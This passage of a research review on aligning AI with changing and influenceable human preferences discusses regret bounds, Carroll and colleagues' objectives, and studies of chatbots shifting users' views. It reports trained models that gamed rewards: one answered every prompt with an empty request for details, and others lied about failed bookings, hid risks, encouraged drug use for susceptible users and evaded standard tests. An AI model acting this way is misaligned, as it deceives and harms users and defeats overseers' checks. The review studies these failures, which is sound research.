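Pásztor and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 rated conversations. They fitted a reward model to each of five qualities, such as correctness and brevity, and defined the preference for one answer over another as the share of the five models that favoured it. They compared 20 answers to each prompt this way and found at least one cycle in 57% of the prompts.

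The same model played both roles, with an instruction to improve the previous answer when it was the Follower. The table shows how often its answers won, in percent, against those of a model trained by Nash learning:

| Size of the starting model | Leader against Nash | Follower against Nash | Follower against its own Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 51.1 | 68.7 |
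| 3 billion | 36.2 | 49.3 | 68.8 |

The Follower reliably improved on the Leader, but at 3 billion parameters it no longer had an advantage over Nash learning, even though it had a second attempt. The largest Leader was still improving when training stopped. In the smallest models, the Follower also improved the Nash model's answers in 60% of cases. Asking the Nash model to revise its own answers gave no gain (49.3%), so the ability to revise came from training and not just from the prompt.

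These scores come from the same preference function that the researchers used for training, which rewarded brevity and simplicity. One version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 85% against its starting point by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. A high score therefore doesn't always mean the answers are useful.

A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used outside benchmarks. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the Leader scored 71.7% and the Follower only 61.9%, below the original model's 67.5%. The Leader's answer might therefore have been better for a user who asked for exactly two sentences.

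Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't interact with users in real time. The Follower receives the Leader's answer but no explanation of what the user disliked about it. If a user wants fewer words and the second answer is a table, her complaint doesn't change which format the model has learned to produce next. The researchers suggest that future versions could ask users about their preferences and personalise the revisions.

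### A preference function that changes during training

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let the preference function change from round to round. They first split it into a ranking and a purely cyclic part. In the example above, the ranking gives log-odds scores of 0.16 for short answers, 0.07 for detailed ones and −0.23 for tables, and the cyclic part adds 0.71 for the majority's choice in every pair. Training gives extra weight to the ranking at first and phases in the cyclic part later. The researchers control this schedule, and it does not track people who change their minds.

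The idealised update uses multiplicative weights. If $P_t(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats an answer from the current policy, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\eta P_t(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}.$$

One step of the proof holds for any sequence of preference functions. With a step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, it gives

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[P_t(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{2}\Big] = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

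Therefore, however preferences change, no fixed policy can do much better on average than the sequence of deployed policies. Because this bounds a form of static regret, which compares the deployed policies only with fixed ones, they can meet the bound and still serve the current user badly.

In the running example, the updates after the user's switch must first undo the earlier ones, as with EvoDPO's refreshed reference. A policy that starts from even odds therefore favours detailed answers until the end of round 100, whatever the step size. With $\eta = 1$, neither "always detailed" nor "always short" beats the deployed policies by more than about 0.2 percentage points on average. By this measure the system has done almost perfectly, yet it has given her the wrong kind of answer in nearly all of the last 50 rounds.

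Huang and colleagues' main theorem bounds how far the average of all the policies so far is from the Nash equilibrium, but only if the preference function settles quickly enough on a final form. Using this average means picking a past version at random for each answer. For the user in the running example, whose preferences change too late for the theorem to apply, the average would give detailed answers 96% of the time after round 100. Cai and colleagues explain that guarantees for the last policy are more desirable because they apply to the model the developer releases.

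The experiments don't test changing users either. With one of the two preference models, the schedule raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate to 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than with a fixed preference function. Training lasted three rounds, and by the third the schedule had given the cyclic part only 42% of its final weight. To follow a user whose preferences change, the update would also need a way to discount old preferences. Saha and Gupta's algorithm does this by returning a small share of weight to every option.

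## What if the model changes the preferences it is learning?

The user in the running example may have started wanting short answers because the assistant had given her 50 long ones. If so, a learner that adapts perfectly is following a preference it helped to create. Static and dynamic regret don't account for this, because they score every alternative against the preferences that actually appeared. Policy regret does account for her reactions, but it scores each course of action by the preferences that course produces. A system therefore has high policy regret if it could have made its users easier to please but didn't.

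### An action that creates its own approval

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The dynamic-reward version has five parts:

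- a set $S$ of states of the world, such as the conversation so far
- a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set $A$ of actions
- a rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ for how the world and the person change after an action
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$

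In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob values each showing at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Let doing nothing be worth 0 in either state. If the system shows him theories for 10 rounds, starting in his natural state, the total is −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his new ones. If each round counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, the first is worth −100 and the other nine are worth +100 each, for a total of 800.

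A system that leaves Bob alone has a dynamic regret of 0, because doing nothing was the best choice in every round given the preferences he had at the time. The system that converts him has a dynamic regret of only 100, all from the first round, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Under policy regret, converting Bob scores better, because leaving him alone counts as a loss of 800 points.

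The same incentive arises with other numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the switch raises the average reward a system can earn afterwards, a system that maximises approval as the person gives it will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, and which function should count can't be decided mathematically. The same numbers could apply to a man who hates exercise until a coaching app gets him started, and many people would want that app to persist.

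### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different notion of what it means for a system to be aligned with a changing person. The last column works out what each would do if Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans for 10 rounds:

| Objective | Who judges each action | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | the person at the start | leaves him alone |
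| Natural shifts | the person as he would have become without the system | leaves him alone |
| Real-time reward | the person at the time | converts him |
| Myopic reward | the person at the time, with no planning beyond the current round | leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at the time, but his preferences must develop as they would without the system | leaves him alone |
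| Final reward | the person at the end | converts him |
| Privileged reward | one version that the developer considers correct | depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | every possible version, and none may be worse off than without the system | leaves him alone |

**Initial preferences.** A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimises it comes close to optimising for users' initial preferences. The system then gains nothing from making later preferences easier to satisfy, but it may keep people's preferences from changing. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him theories and would win him back if he lost interest. Retraining may not help, since a person whose preferences the system has preserved will ask for the same thing again. The objective can also move people away from their initial preferences. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet,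 although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, while he values every later round at −10.

The natural-shifts objective avoids some of this lock-in by following the preferences Derek would have developed without the system. Under this objective, the system still makes him a poet if his ambition would have lasted without it, and it gets no reward for helping people develop better preferences than they would have on their own.

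**Current preferences.** Real-time reward allows any influence that increases total reward within the planning horizon. Under myopic reward, the system has no reason to accept a loss now in order to change people for later gain, so it leaves Bob alone because the first showing would lose 100 points. But myopic reward doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, pleases a reader now and lowers her trust later, so a myopic system always picks it, while one that plans further ahead would avoid it. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence on preferences, which leaves doing nothing as the only option in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider. An assistant under this rule could hardly explain anything, because a good explanation often changes what the user wants next.

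**Final preferences.** The main argument for this objective is that people often judge better in hindsight. But it also permits the most influence. Converting Bob raises the system's score even if there is only one round, because the converted Bob does the judging. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this objective, since raters judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. The objective discourages an action only if the person's later self would object to it, so the system might refuse something she badly wants today because she will regret it in ten years.

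**Privileged preferences.** A developer could instead treat one version of the person as the authority, such as a well-informed version free of known biases. The system may then influence the person in any way this version endorses, even if that overrides what the person wants now. If the developer picks Derek's ambition as the correct preference, Derek still ends up as an unhappy poet.

ParetoUD gives no version that authority. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. It then picks an acceptable policy that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This allows influence that all the versions welcome, but any one version can veto a policy. Bob's two versions disagree about every showing, so the system can never act.

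Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

### Should a system leave preferences alone?

Suppose the user in the running example wants shorter answers from request 51 onward because the assistant has taught her the subject and she no longer needs the background. This change is a sign of success, and following her earlier preference would treat her as if she were still a beginner. Teaching and therapy are valuable largely because they change people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

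Suppose a user asks for short answers because the model's long ones were padded and she has given up on getting a good explanation. The record of her choices could look the same as if she simply preferred short answers. A system rewarded for satisfying her would benefit from lowering her standards. Her later satisfaction would not justify this, because the system had produced the standard she judges by. This is a reason to prevent models from changing users' preferences, and it is stronger when the user can't see the influence or easily undo it.

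Some conflicts remain even without manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. Obeying the later request respects her freedom to change her mind, but she gave the earlier instruction for moments like this.

How a preference changed therefore matters as well as what it became. Reward functions in this framework score actions and outcomes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending them to score the transitions between preferences. A developer could then let users' preferences change freely without rewarding the system for changing them. However, it is difficult to tell how those preferences would have changed without the system, since friends, work and advertising also shift people's tastes.

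### Guarantees when tastes follow what people see

Some theory covers users whose tastes respond to the system, but it was developed for recommendation. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that shows a menu $K$ of $k$ items out of $n$ in each round. The user picks one. Her memory $v$ records each item's share of her past choices, and it determines a score $s_i(v)$ for every item. She picks item $i$ with probability

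$$\frac{s_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in K} s_j(v)}.$$

The recommender gets only bandit feedback on its payoff, and it must keep the user's overall consumption varied. The payoff might be advertising revenue, so low regret here doesn't mean she is well served.

Agarwal and Brown prove that worst-case regret must grow in proportion to $T$ when the recommender is compared with either the best fixed mix of menus or the best mix of items it could induce from a balanced history. Knowing exactly how tastes respond doesn't help, because some rewards depend on habits that the recommender has to build before it knows which habit will be rewarded.

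In a small example, a recommender shows a user two of three items each round. C always has a score of 0.5, while A and B each score 0.1 plus 0.9 times their share of past choices. No choice earns points in the first half. In the second half, either A or B earns 1 point per choice, and the recommender can't know in advance which. If it is A, a recommender that always showed A with C would earn about 27 points per 100 rounds in a long run, because the user comes to pick A 54% of the time. If the recommender instead split the first half equally between A and B, each paired with C, the user picks A only 33% of the time at the start of the second half. Showing A every round from then on raises this to only 41% by the end, for about 19 points per 100 rounds. A longer run doesn't close the gap, because the new choices then have more past choices to outweigh.

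Agarwal and Brown restore a guarantee by restricting the benchmark to mixes of items that the recommender could bring about immediately, whatever the user's history. Their algorithm first learns how her tastes respond by keeping her history close to balanced, and then optimises. Its regret against sufficiently varied mixes of this kind is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee needs two conditions:

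- Every item keeps a score of at least $\lambda > 0$, so the user never rejects anything completely.
- Her behaviour near a balanced history reveals how she would behave after any other history. Without this, learning can take exponentially many rounds.

The restricted benchmark can be easy to beat. In the example, a user who had chosen only B would pick A at most 17% of the time, so the benchmark earns at most 8 points per 100 rounds, and the recommender that earned 19 already beats it. Agarwal and Brown show that the benchmark is more meaningful when $\lambda$ is large enough, because it then comes close to every highly varied mix of items. Requiring variety also keeps the recommender away from habits it could not later reverse.

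The theory doesn't transfer easily to an assistant that offers two answers. Agarwal and Brown show that $\lambda \ge k^2/n$ is enough for the learning stage, where scores can't exceed 1. If the two answers come from ten styles, even the least popular style must score at least 0.4 to meet this condition, and with three styles no score could meet it. The guarantees for assistance games also failed under adaptive change, so no result here covers a language model whose users' preferences respond to its answers.

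### Do models learn to win approval by manipulation?

A model can try to manipulate people and fail, or change their preferences without being trained to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures a model's manipulative behaviour (propensity) separately from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy). Its experiments involved people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

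The clearest evidence on what training teaches a model is now two years old. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training in four settings:

| Setting | What the model learned |
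|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | to encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted approval for it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | to claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | to leave out its negative consequences |
| Political questions | to agree with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers then let only some of the users reward such answers. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. The small share offers little protection, because the average reward splits into two parts:

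$$J(\pi) = (1-\varepsilon)\,J_{\text{other}}(\pi) + \varepsilon\, J_{\text{susceptible}}(\pi),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of susceptible users. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can maximise each part separately, and the best behaviour towards susceptible users is the same whether $\varepsilon$ is 2% or 50%. A smaller share only gives training fewer examples to learn from. It also makes the problem harder to find, since standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the 2% model and the original.

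Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This helped in some settings, and no version of the filter was clearly best. With the filter, the booking model stopped lying about its failures and instead nudged users out of wanting to travel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

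The simulated users rewarded manipulation because the researchers had instructed them to. The experiments show that models trained this way learn to exploit weaknesses in feedback, but not how many real people have those weaknesses. The GPT-4o update is a milder case with real users, although their ratings were only one suspected cause of the model's flattery. Neither case shows that anyone's preferences changed.

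### Do conversations change what people want?

Studies of people have begun to answer this, using models that nobody was retraining on the participants' approval. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned the type of topic at random and asked before and after whether participants would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

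| Topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so something else that happened that month could explain part of the overall change. The difference between topics is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned their topics. Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not track whom participants actually turned to.

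The change may also be legitimate. In the team's shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes rated its emotional support higher than they had expected to. Some may have learned that it was better than they thought. A preference formed that way is different from one that a system has cultivated to keep them talking, but a survey would record both the same way.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a less benign pattern. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points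 by the twentieth session. These versions still left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

A company that trained on first-day ratings would therefore overestimate how much people keep enjoying this behaviour. Return visits could also mislead it, because people may come back for something they enjoy less and less.

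Deliberate persuasion can also have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, while ratings in a control condition hardly moved. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle as the explanation. The sample was small and young, and the chatbot was following instructions to persuade, so the study is weak evidence of what a model would do after training on approval.

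### When a system learns back its own influence

Repeated updates could turn a small influence into a large one. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one language model and $N-1$ users who are all trying to estimate the same fact. The model gives each user's view a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the model's view a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. Nobody allows for the fact that the views coming back already contain their own. The group is certain to fail to converge on the truth if

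$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence in an old view grows each time it passes from the users to the model and back. With 100 users and weights of 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after 20 loops the group is about 45 times as confident in the same evidence. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so the earliest errors outweigh them. With weights of 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so confidence in old views shrinks with each loop and the group finds the truth.

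Qiu and colleagues argue that giving each user a personal model merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones are less prone to lock-in. With one user, $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ itself must exceed 1, so either she must trust the model more than her own evidence or the model must trust her more than its own. The formula also leaves out independent fact-checking, which would work against lock-in.

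In a simulation with 100 language-model agents, opinions on each of four topics converged near one extreme. Evidence from real users is weaker. In WildChat, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster after OpenAI switched to newer versions of GPT. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Messages also show what people ask about, which is only a rough guide to what they believe.

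None of these studies trains a model on the approval of the same people whose preferences it measures. A company could test the whole loop by leaving a random group of users on an old checkpoint, as in the test suggested for Cursor, and asking both groups what they want, outside the product, before and after. If the preferences of the group whose model kept learning moved further towards the model's existing behaviour than the other group's did, the updates would probably be the cause. Williams and colleagues warn that such a test could be unethical for subjects like drug use, but a company could run it on the length or tone of answers.
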